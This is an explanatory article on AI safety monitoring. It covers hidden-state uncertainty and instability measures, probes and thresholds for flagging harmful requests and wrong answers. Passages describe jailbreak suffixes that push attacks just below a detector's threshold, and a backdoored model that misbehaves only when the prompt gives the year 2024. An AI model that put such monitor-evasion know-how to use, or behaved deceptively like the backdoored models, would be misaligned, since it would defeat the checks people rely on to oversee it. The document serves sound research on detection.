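# Uncertainty and instability in a language model's hidden states as triggers for intervention

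## Hidden states, risk scores and triggers: the basic terms

A language model computes long lists of numbers before it produces each word. Some safety methods read these numbers while the model runs, measure how uncertain the model is or how much its internal state shifts, and combine the measurements into a single risk score. If the score passes a fixed value, software intervenes by refusing the request, stopping the answer, steering the model's computation or sending the case to a stronger check. Researchers have tested these scores on factual mistakes, harmful requests and misbehaviour by the model.

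Say a user types "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" The model splits the question into nine pieces and computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each piece at each stage of processing. These vectors are the hidden states. A monitoring program uses the hidden states from a middle stage to measure the model's uncertainty about the next word and its instability, which is how much the state changes between one point and another. The program rescales and averages the two measurements to get a risk score of 0.80 (all figures in this example are illustrative). This is above the operator's threshold of 0.50, so it raises an alarm. The trigger, which is the rule that turns a risk score into an intervention, holds the answer back and forwards the question to a second, slower model. That model classes the question as ordinary programming help, and the answer is released after a short,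 unnecessary delay.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The pieces are called tokens. Most are whole words, and some are parts of words or punctuation marks. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) gives the dimensions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The largest version turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes it through 48 processing stages called layers, each of which returns a new vector of the same size. A last matrix converts the final vector into 50,257 numbers, one for each possible next token. The nine-token question about Python therefore produces 9 × 48 = 432 hidden states, or about 690,000 numbers, before the model outputs anything.

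A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as follows, leaving out a normalisation:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part transforms each token's state separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, which already includes the attention part's contribution. In GPT-style models, attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "kill" cannot contain anything about "Python", which comes later in the question.

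One vector of 1,600 numbers means little on its own. Instability measures compare it with a neighbour, and there are three directions in which to look for one:

- **Across layers.** Keep the token and move through the layers. By the equation above, the difference between neighbouring states is exactly what the later layer added.
- **Across tokens.** Keep the layer and move along the text, to see how the state, or a measurement taken from it, changes as the request unfolds. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, do this with uncertainty: at one middle layer they compute the share of steps from token to token at which it moves in a given direction.
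- **Across altered inputs.** Keep the layer and the position, change the request slightly ("stop" for "kill", say), run the model again and compare. Each alteration costs another run, whereas one run supplies everything the other two comparisons need.

### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

The final matrix, usually written $W_U$, exists to convert the last layer's state into a prediction. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, consists of applying it early:

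$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell, \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}(\text{logits}_\ell)$$

The logits are raw scores, one per vocabulary token. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three words and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This calculation gives a next-token distribution at any layer, even in the middle of the network, and one can then compute that distribution's entropy (its spread, which is zero when one token is certain).

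The results on GPT-2 look sensible. For a text that breaks off at "an aut", the top prediction is "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. Predictions from very early layers are often nonsense, and according to the post, the lens recovers only some of what a hidden state contains.

But nothing in training requires a middle layer to store information in the format that $W_U$ decodes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the lens's errors. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the same comparison between the final outputs of a small and a much larger model of one family gave 0.0068 bits. To reduce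 these errors, the tuned lens fits a small correction for each layer that brings the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. The correction has to be trained, but on ordinary text without labels.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the plain lens is informative in the final third of a network but tends to produce gibberish or high-entropy distributions in early layers. High entropy at layer 2 may therefore reflect a format mismatch rather than uncertainty, which matters for any risk score that uses entropy. Nikolenko and colleagues use the plain lens and list this distortion among their limitations. The layer they report for Llama-3.1-8B is 22 of 32, about where the final third begins. Even an undistorted reading is provisional, because later layers can overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

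### Probes, and measures that need no training

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on hidden states to predict a property such as harmfulness. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe several kinds that Google tested for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest has one weight for each number in the hidden state. It computes a weighted sum for every token, averages over the $n$ tokens of the request and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

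$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until examples labelled harmful score high and the others low.

An accurate probe shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues add that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property in its training examples. This second problem matters much more for an alarm, because the correlated feature may be absent when the property is present.

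Entropy can be computed without labelled examples, and papers call such measures training-free. The term slightly overstates the case, because someone still has to choose the layer and determine whether a rise or a fall in the measure indicates risk. Nikolenko and colleagues found that entropy tends to fall along harmful requests in Llama and Qwen models and to rise in Gemma, so they estimated the direction for each model on separate data. A single plus or minus sign is far less to learn than the 1,600 weights of a linear probe on GPT-2, so it is harder to overfit.

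### Detection, false alarms and ranking

Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same ten requests, half of them harmful.

| Request | Class | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for lentil soup | benign | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Summary of a meeting | benign | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Translation of a birthday card | benign | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Explanation of compound interest | benign | 0.30 | 0.30 |
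| Killing a frozen Python process | benign | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Email posing as a bank to steal passwords | harmful | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Forged prescription | harmful | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Tracking a former partner in secret | harmful | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Program that locks a hospital's files | harmful | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Home-made explosive | harmful | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.50, detector A raises an alarm on all five harmful requests, so its detection rate, the share of harmful requests it flags, is 100%. It also raises an alarm on the Python question, one of the five benign requests, so its false alarm rate is 20%.

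AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's performance, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. Pairing every harmful request with every benign one here gives 25 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the harmful request scores higher, with a tie counted as half, as in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026). For detector A, the request about the explosive scores higher than all five benign requests, and the other four harmful requests each score higher than four, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

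Detector B also scores 21/25. Four of its harmful requests beat all five benign ones, and the bank email beats only the soup.

If the operator accepts no false alarms, detector A needs a threshold of 0.80, at which it catches only the explosives request, a detection rate of 20%. Detector B can keep its threshold at 0.50 and catch four of the five harmful requests. To catch the bank email as well, its threshold would have to drop below 0.12, which would cause false alarms on four of the five benign requests. The two detectors have the same AUROC but give the operator quite different choices. The AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use.

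The same thing happens at full size. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They set its threshold so that about 5% of harmless prompts from real users would raise an alarm. They then gave the model Llama-2 850 harmful requests, with and without a suffix designed to get round safety training. MTK caught 93.5% of the requests without the suffix but only 11.2% with it, though AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.940. The attacks still scored higher than most harmless prompts, but most fell just below the threshold. On an older set of 500 prompts with the same kind of suffix, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Accepting slightly more false alarms would therefore have caught every attack in that set, but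 an operator who doesn't yet have examples of an attack cannot know at which threshold detection will rise so sharply.

Detector A did badly on the toy set because of one hard benign input, a harmless request that resembles harmful ones in topic, wording or form. Programmers, for example, routinely use the words "kill" and "process". Kramár and colleagues chose the cyber domain partly because it has many such cases, since requests from attackers look very much like requests from people who defend networks. The number of hard benign inputs in a test can decide its result. Nikolenko and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.941 for their best entropy measure on Llama-3.1-8B when the benign prompts were ordinary chat requests and a second, rather easy set. The mean fell to 0.348 against benign prompts that other researchers had written to resemble harmful ones. This is well below chance, and means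 that the harmless request got the more suspicious score in about 65 of 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their measure responds to how a prompt is built, not to whether it is harmful.

The operator sets the threshold before use on a set of examples called the calibration set. The threshold's reliability depends on how closely those examples resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on tidy instruction-style prompts. MTK then raised alarms on between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in one collection from real users, depending on the model.

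### Why look inside at all

The most obvious reason to use hidden states is their low cost. The model already computes them when it answers, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can double the bill if it is as capable as the model it monitors. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their chosen probe at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's. A logit-lens reading requires one extra matrix multiplication per token and layer. Measures that alter the input lose this saving because the model must run again on each altered version.

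The model computes the hidden states for a request before it produces the first word of its answer, so an alarm can come before the user sees anything.

A model's text may also not reveal the problem. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that behaves well for deceptive reasons. Checking the reasoning a model writes before its answer is not a sure solution, because the model produces that text too. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a planted backdoor. The models answered normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and misbehaved when it gave 2024, so tests that never mention 2024 would find nothing wrong. A probe built from little more than the difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" detected the triggered cases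 with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this encouraging result to how far apart the planted behaviour had pushed the hidden states. Deception that arose in ordinary training may not separate them as much, and a result for a probe does not carry over to entropy or any other measure of uncertainty.

Detectors that use internal signals do not always beat those that use only the text, either. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple check on how improbable a prompt's wording is. On three of their four models, it caught every suffix attack at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, while the detectors based on internals caught almost none. Averaged over twelve families of attack, the wording check was mostly weaker, because fluent attacks contain no odd wording to find. Each method therefore catches some attacks that the other misses. Reading hidden states also requires access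 to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model normally lack.

### From image classifiers to jailbreaks

The basic idea comes from work on classifiers, especially image classifiers. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether the probability a classifier gives to its top answer could be used to detect its errors and inputs unlike anything in its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with naming the second task "out-of-distribution detection". The probabilities could not be taken at face value, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits mostly got even higher values, so ranking inputs by confidence still worked, with an AUROC of 0.90.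 The paper, which also tested text and speech, used AUROC because it does not require choosing a threshold.

Language model researchers adopted the same kind of measurement to find factual errors. *LLM Microscope* (2025) examines what a model's internals reveal about whether its answer is correct. Researchers also began using the measurement to detect attacks, generally later but with some overlap in time. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of predictions from layer to layer to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a model's input. Their detection accuracy was often near-perfect. Later papers studied jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around safety training. The term is sometimes used loosely. Nikolenko and colleagues took their "jailbreaks" from standard collections of harmful requests and did not check whether the prompts draw a harmful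 answer.

The methods for measuring uncertainty have changed less than their target, which has shifted from error to harm. A digit classifier that splits its probability between 1 and 7 is more likely to be wrong, so low confidence is a direct sign of likely error. Uncertainty has no such direct link to harm, because the next word of a request for a forged prescription may be easy to predict. Nikolenko and colleagues note that the entropy they measure also depends on ambiguous language, how the text splits into tokens and the length of the prompt.

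## Measuring uncertainty from hidden states

A model's uncertainty about the next word can be high while its uncertainty about the answer is low, or the reverse. Measures of uncertainty differ in which of the two they respond to, and they vary widely in how much computation they need. The one that needs least uses one distribution from one layer, while others need ten complete answers to the same question.

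### Entropy at one layer

The logit lens gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ a probability $p_\ell(v)$ at layer $\ell$. The entropy of this distribution is

$$H_\ell = -\sum_{v \in V} p_\ell(v)\,\log p_\ell(v)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first token contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.25 and each of the others contributes −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.23, for a total of 0.94 nats. Four equal probabilities would give ln 4 = 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. The maximum for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is 10.8 nats. The calculation needs only the hidden state and the model's output matrix.

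Entropy gives one value per token, so scoring a whole answer requires combining these values, usually by averaging them. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) averaged the entropy of the final layer's distribution over all the tokens that three recent open models wrote while reasoning. On four sets of questions, from trivia to olympiad mathematics, this average separated wrong answers from right ones with a modest mean AUROC of 0.673. Counting the tokens did slightly better, at 0.686, because the models tended to reason for longer on questions they got wrong. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.524 for token count, close to chance, but only to about 0.66 for entropy, so entropy carries some information about errors that length does not. Entropy measured at a middle layer would also reflect the logit lens's format errors.

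A more basic problem is that token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. A model asked for the capital of France may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", all of which lead to the same answer. The entropy at the first token can therefore be high even when there is no uncertainty about the city.

### The spread of several answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, get round this by comparing whole answers inside the model. They put the same question to the model $K = 10$ times with random sampling, so that the answers can differ, and keep one hidden state per answer, that of the last token at a middle layer. These states form the columns of a matrix $Z$. The score, which they call EigenScore, is

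$$\Sigma = Z^\top J Z, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

$J$ subtracts the mean of each state's entries from that state. $\Sigma$ is then a 10 × 10 table of how closely each pair of answers agrees. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how far the ten states extend in one of ten perpendicular directions. The constant $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps every eigenvalue above zero so that its logarithm is defined.

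When asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B gave the same answer in every sample. One eigenvalue was 5.23, because $J$ does not remove what the answers have in common, and the other nine were at the floor of 0.001. With base-10 logarithms, which the published numbers imply, the score is (0.72 − 9 × 3)/10 = −2.63. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave answers that included the small intestine, the liver and fatty tissues. Seven eigenvalues were above the floor, and the score was −1.40. The threshold for this set of questions was −1.74, so only the second question was flagged.

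Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the entropy of a Gaussian cloud of points equals half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant. EigenScore would then measure entropy over positions in the hidden-state space instead of over tokens. Ten points give little evidence that the cloud is Gaussian, so the tests matter more than the derivation.

With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 on questions about a conversation, compared with 0.748 for the overlap in wording between the sampled answers and 0.641 for average token probability. On trivia questions, average token probability did slightly better than EigenScore, with 0.836 compared with 0.827. Most trivia answers are one or two words long, which leaves little variation in wording for EigenScore to remove. Hidden states from near the middle of the network worked clearly better than those from the first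 or last layers.

Computing the score takes 0.06 seconds. Nearly all the time goes into generating the additional answers, and results kept improving up to about 15 answers. A trigger based on EigenScore also can't fire until the model has written them all, so it loses the early detection that makes hidden states attractive.

### Semantic entropy and the probes that predict it

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It also needs several sampled answers, but it sorts them by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the sorting. A second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. If group $j$ contains $c_j$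 of the $N$ answers, then

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_j \frac{c_j}{N}\log\frac{c_j}{N}$$

Suppose seven of ten answers name Paris as the capital of France, each in different words, and the other three name Naples, Rome and Berlin. The semantic entropy is 0.94 nats, as in the four-token example, and would be the same if all seven had used identical words.

Sampling makes this method take five to ten times as much computation as answering once, and the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) reduced the computation with a statistical estimate that also uses each answer's probability and draws more answers for harder questions. Their method detected errors as well as the original method with 59% of the samples.

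Kossen and colleagues wanted to avoid sampling once a system is in use. They first computed semantic entropy from ten answers to each training question. They then labelled each question "high" or "low", choosing the cut-off that minimised the total squared distance between the values and their group's mean. Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels depend only on how much the model's own answers differ in meaning.

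The probes predicted the label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 from the hidden state at the end of an answer. They did only slightly worse from the state at the last token of the question, which would suit a trigger because it is available before the model starts writing. Some of the highest values should be treated with caution because they came from a biomedical set with many yes–no questions. Answers to such questions can differ in few ways, so a probe can score well by recognising the type of question. Kossen and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, though its training data had contained no such passages.

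An obvious alternative to a semantic entropy probe is an accuracy probe, which is trained directly on answers labelled right or wrong. The two types detected wrong answers about equally well on the kinds of questions they were trained on, with average AUROC differences between −0.020 and +0.028. On kinds of questions absent from training, the semantic entropy probes did better in all six combinations of model and answer length, by 0.022 to 0.105. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn something specific to its training set, such as a subject in which the model often fails, whereas uncertainty is a property of the model and carries over to new kinds of questions. In support, they report that hidden states predict semantic entropy better than they predict correctness. Neither type of probe performed as well as semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers.

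Later researchers still use the idea, often as a tool for something else. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) defines uncertainty as semantic entropy and trains probes on it at an early, a middle and a late layer. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports that hidden states fall into distinct regions according to how probable the meaning of the upcoming text is, and uses a predictor based on this to speed up generation. For multiple-choice questions, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) groups answers by the chosen letter instead of using a second language model.

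Semantic entropy no longer stands out as a detector. In the comparison by Braun and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.678 with ten sampled answers, while plain average token entropy had 0.673 with one. The gap shrank to 0.001 once they controlled for length. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 16 detectors, including semantic entropy and EigenScore, across 17 datasets. A detector's performance depended on the task and the model, so an AUROC from one model and one type of question is weak grounds for choosing a measure. Access to internals raised the best attainable results but did not reliably improve detection, and gathering the evidence, for instance by sampling, often took most of the computation.

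### Distance from a benign reference set

Mahalanobis distance starts from a collection of ordinary requests. The operator runs the model on each one, stores the hidden state at a fixed layer and position, and computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $S$ of these states. A new request with hidden state $h$ then gets the score

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much benign requests vary along it. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A state that differs from the mean by 2 in only the first number has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A state that differs by 2 in only the second number has a distance of 4, because benign requests hardly ever differ that much there. The straight-line distance would be 2 in both cases.

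Scoring a request takes one run of the model and one multiplication by a stored matrix. Building the reference set is harder. For a GPT-2 hidden state of 1,600 numbers, $S$ has about 1.28 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the set contains more than 1,600 requests. A common remedy is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry, as Chen and colleagues do with $\alpha$. Like a calibration set, the reference set must also resemble real traffic. Otherwise, a harmless poem in Finnish may get an alarming score because every stored request was in English.

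This distance measures how unfamiliar an input is. Papers often list it among uncertainty measures, but its formula does not include next-token probabilities. If a prompt repeats one random string of characters forty times, the model can predict the next character almost perfectly, so entropy is near zero, but the hidden states probably lie far from those of ordinary requests. "Suggest a name for my cat" is the opposite case, a familiar request with a wide choice of next words. A harmful request in everyday language may be just as familiar as the cat request.

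Chen and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the difference matters in practice. They tried to detect wrong answers with the energy score, which other researchers had developed to detect unfamiliar inputs. On two sets of questions about a supplied text, its AUROC across three models was between 0.36 and 0.52, which is about chance or worse. On two sets without a text, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.71, lower than that of every other method they tested.

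### One score, several causes

Sampled answers may disagree because the model lacks the fact, because the question allows more than one answer, or because the answers differ only in wording. The appendix to *INSIDE* includes an example of each from LLaMA-7B.

When asked whom the United States won its independence from, the model answered "britain", "england" and "great britain". Average token probability and wording overlap both raised false alarms, but EigenScore was −2.23, below its threshold of −1.74, so it raised no alarm. When asked when "they" stopped saying Mass in Latin, the model mostly answered 1969 and once 1965. The question asks for one date, but the reference answer, "from 1967 onwards", describes a drawn-out change. EigenScore was −1.59, which raised an alarm. When asked for the second book in the Alchemyst series, the model evidently did not know and produced titles such as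 "the magician's nephew" and "the magician in amsterdam". The score was −1.41, also above the threshold.

EigenScore thus handled the different wordings correctly but flagged ill-posed questions and missing knowledge in the same way. Asking for clarification would help with an ill-posed question, while a search would help with missing knowledge. Uncertainty that lies in the question or the world is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that more knowledge would remove is called *epistemic*. Semantic entropy also combines the two, as Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge.

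Braun and colleagues tried to separate kinds of uncertainty inside the hidden state. They distinguish ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The construction starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, which a small language model assigns to the four kinds. For each word, the researchers compute the direction in a middle layer's hidden state that would raise the word's score at the output. This resembles the logit lens run backwards, with a correction for the later layers: a matrix of average derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the middle state on the final one. For each kind, they average the directions of the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words. After a step that makes the four resulting directions $u_c$ perpendicular, the reading for kind $c$ at token $t$ is

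$$\alpha_{t,c} = u_c^\top \frac{h_t}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

None of this requires answers labelled right or wrong. To get an overall score, Braun and colleagues take the readings at the token that ends the model's reasoning, combine them into one number that grows with alignment to any of the four directions, and multiply it by the average token entropy. This score had the highest mean AUROC of the 13 methods they compared, 0.711. Among answers of similar length, its AUROC was about 0.69, compared with 0.66 for entropy alone, so the readings add only a little to entropy.

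It is less clear whether they identify the right *kind* of uncertainty, because these benchmarks test only the total. In one example, a model answers whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The uncertainty is classified as incompleteness where the answer mentions what Shakespeare never specified, and as conflicting evidence where it contrasts Hamlet's love with his cruelty. Those classifications are sensible, but the uncertainty at the word "play" in the same answer is classified as ambiguity. The map shows only each kind's share of a token's uncertainty, so even a token with hardly any uncertainty gets a full breakdown into four kinds.

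Braun and colleagues also steered the models, by adding one of the directions to the hidden states:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \lambda\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,u_c$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength as a fraction of the state's length. The models' answers then became hesitant even on simple questions, and pushing along the ambiguity direction in the middle of a line of reasoning made a model's reasoning less confident in that passage. This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it is weakened by the fact that the researchers built them from words of doubt, so pushing along them should make such words more likely in any case. The entropy in the overall score also still includes harmless variation in wording, which none of the four kinds covers.

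### Confident wrong answers

LLaMA-7B answered the Stanley Cup question with the Detroit Red Wings in every sample, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63. It was also −2.63 when the model correctly answered "electors" ten times in a row to a question about the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Semantic entropy is zero for both. A semantic entropy probe would have learned to give both a low score, because "low" is the correct training label whenever the samples agree. Mahalanobis distance is unlikely to help with a question as ordinary as the Stanley Cup one.

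Chen and colleagues observed that extreme values in the hidden states tend to accompany repeated wrong answers, so they cut off the top and bottom 0.2% of values before computing the score. This raised AUROC by at most 0.018.

Such errors are not rare. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer even though it demonstrably knows the right one. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, for example after a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the new errors. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated wrong from right answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. In *HACK*, a follow-up with more prompts, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found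 a range of 9% to 43% across models and measures.

The share of these errors that counted as certain depended on the measure. For Mistral on one set of questions, it was 42% by the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable first tokens and 20% by semantic entropy. Training a model to follow instructions increased the certainty of its errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had 0.9 or more. The certain errors also recurred on the same questions under different prompts far more often than a random selection of errors would, which is evidence against treating them as noise in an otherwise good measure.

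Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, dropped the requirement that the model know the answer. They sampled 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
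| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy's collapse on these errors is almost guaranteed by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected them for the agreement that semantic entropy measures. The probe's result is more informative, because the probe was trained on right and wrong answers and could have used anything in the hidden state, yet it also lost much of its accuracy. So at least part of the difficulty comes from what the hidden states contain, and a better formula for uncertainty would not remove that part.

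In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Uncertainty measures therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Adding a second model did help. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model under test, a second model of 3 billion parameters raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, depending on the second model's family. Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869, but that means running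 a model ten times as large to check every answer. The best weighting in that case gave no weight to the probe on the smaller model's hidden states.

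## Measuring instability in hidden states

Entropy describes a model at one point in its computation, while instability measures compare hidden states across layers, tokens or altered inputs. A model can be stable in one of these comparisons and unstable in another, so "instability" is ambiguous unless the comparison is specified.

### The path through the layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, treat the hidden states at successive layers as points on a path. At each layer they average the states of all the tokens in an answer. This gives one point per layer, from $h_0$ (the input vectors, before any layer has changed them) to $h_L$ (the last layer). Each step between neighbouring points has a length and an angle:

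$$M_\ell = \lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert, \qquad A_\ell=\arccos\frac{h_{\ell+1}^\top h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

The length of a step is the distance the state moves, and its angle is the angle between the states before and after the step, measured at the origin. A step that only makes the state longer therefore has an angle of zero. Wang and colleagues divide each length by the distance from $h_0$ to $h_L$ and each angle by the angle between $h_0$ and $h_L$, then average each over the steps. Their simplest score, CoE-R (for Chain-of-Embedding), is the average length minus the average angle, and a higher score should indicate a correct answer.

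The table shows three paths through a hypothetical three-layer model whose hidden states have only two numbers each. All three paths start at (3, 0) and end at (0, 3).

| Path | States | Average length | Average angle | CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 3) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Turning back | (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 3) | 0.56 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Wide detour | (3, 0), (6, 3), (3, 6), (0, 3) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

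On the straight path, the average step covers a third of the total distance and a third of the total angle. Turning back raises both averages, but CoE-R hardly changes because it subtracts the average angle from the average distance. The wide detour triples the length of the path without adding to the angle, so it gets by far the highest score.

In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had longer steps and smaller angles on average than wrong answers. Only the angle behaved as one would expect of "instability", since more movement was a sign of a correct answer. Wang and colleagues explain this by analogy with people, who think along longer paths when they deliberate than when they answer by intuition. The analogy is loose, and the pattern does not hold for every model. On mathematics questions, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.758 with Qwen2-7B but 0.384, worse than chance, with the older Qwen1.5-7B. A second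 score, CoE-C, did much better on the older model, at 0.772. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow with length $M_\ell$ and direction $A_\ell$ and takes the length of the average arrow, which limits the effect of a single abnormally long step.

### Why longer vectors need normalising

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the state tends to grow longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$. The state's length is then about 2 after four layers and about 10 after a hundred. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the length can grow linearly if the layers' outputs point in roughly the same direction.

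A late layer must therefore add a longer vector to turn the state by the same angle. Adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees but a state of length 10 by less than 6. Raw step lengths would make late layers look unstable on every request. They also include changes in the state's length, but in current designs a layer's computation depends far more on the state's direction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that this is because each layer normalises its input first.

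Dividing by the overall distance, as Wang and colleagues do, makes different answers comparable. But every step in the path has the same divisor, so long late steps still dominate the average. Dividing each step by the current length of the state would correct for that. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured each layer's relative contribution this way in Llama 3.1 70B. The contributions dropped sharply near the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers, where they rose again. A monitor should therefore compare each step with the usual value at the same layer, or it will raise false alarms at the ordinary jump near the output.

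### The spread of states across layers

In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the Chain-of-Embedding lengths and angles on other datasets with two models. Right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and the position of right answers relative to wrong ones differed between the models. They also found pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with identical CoE-C scores but visibly different paths.

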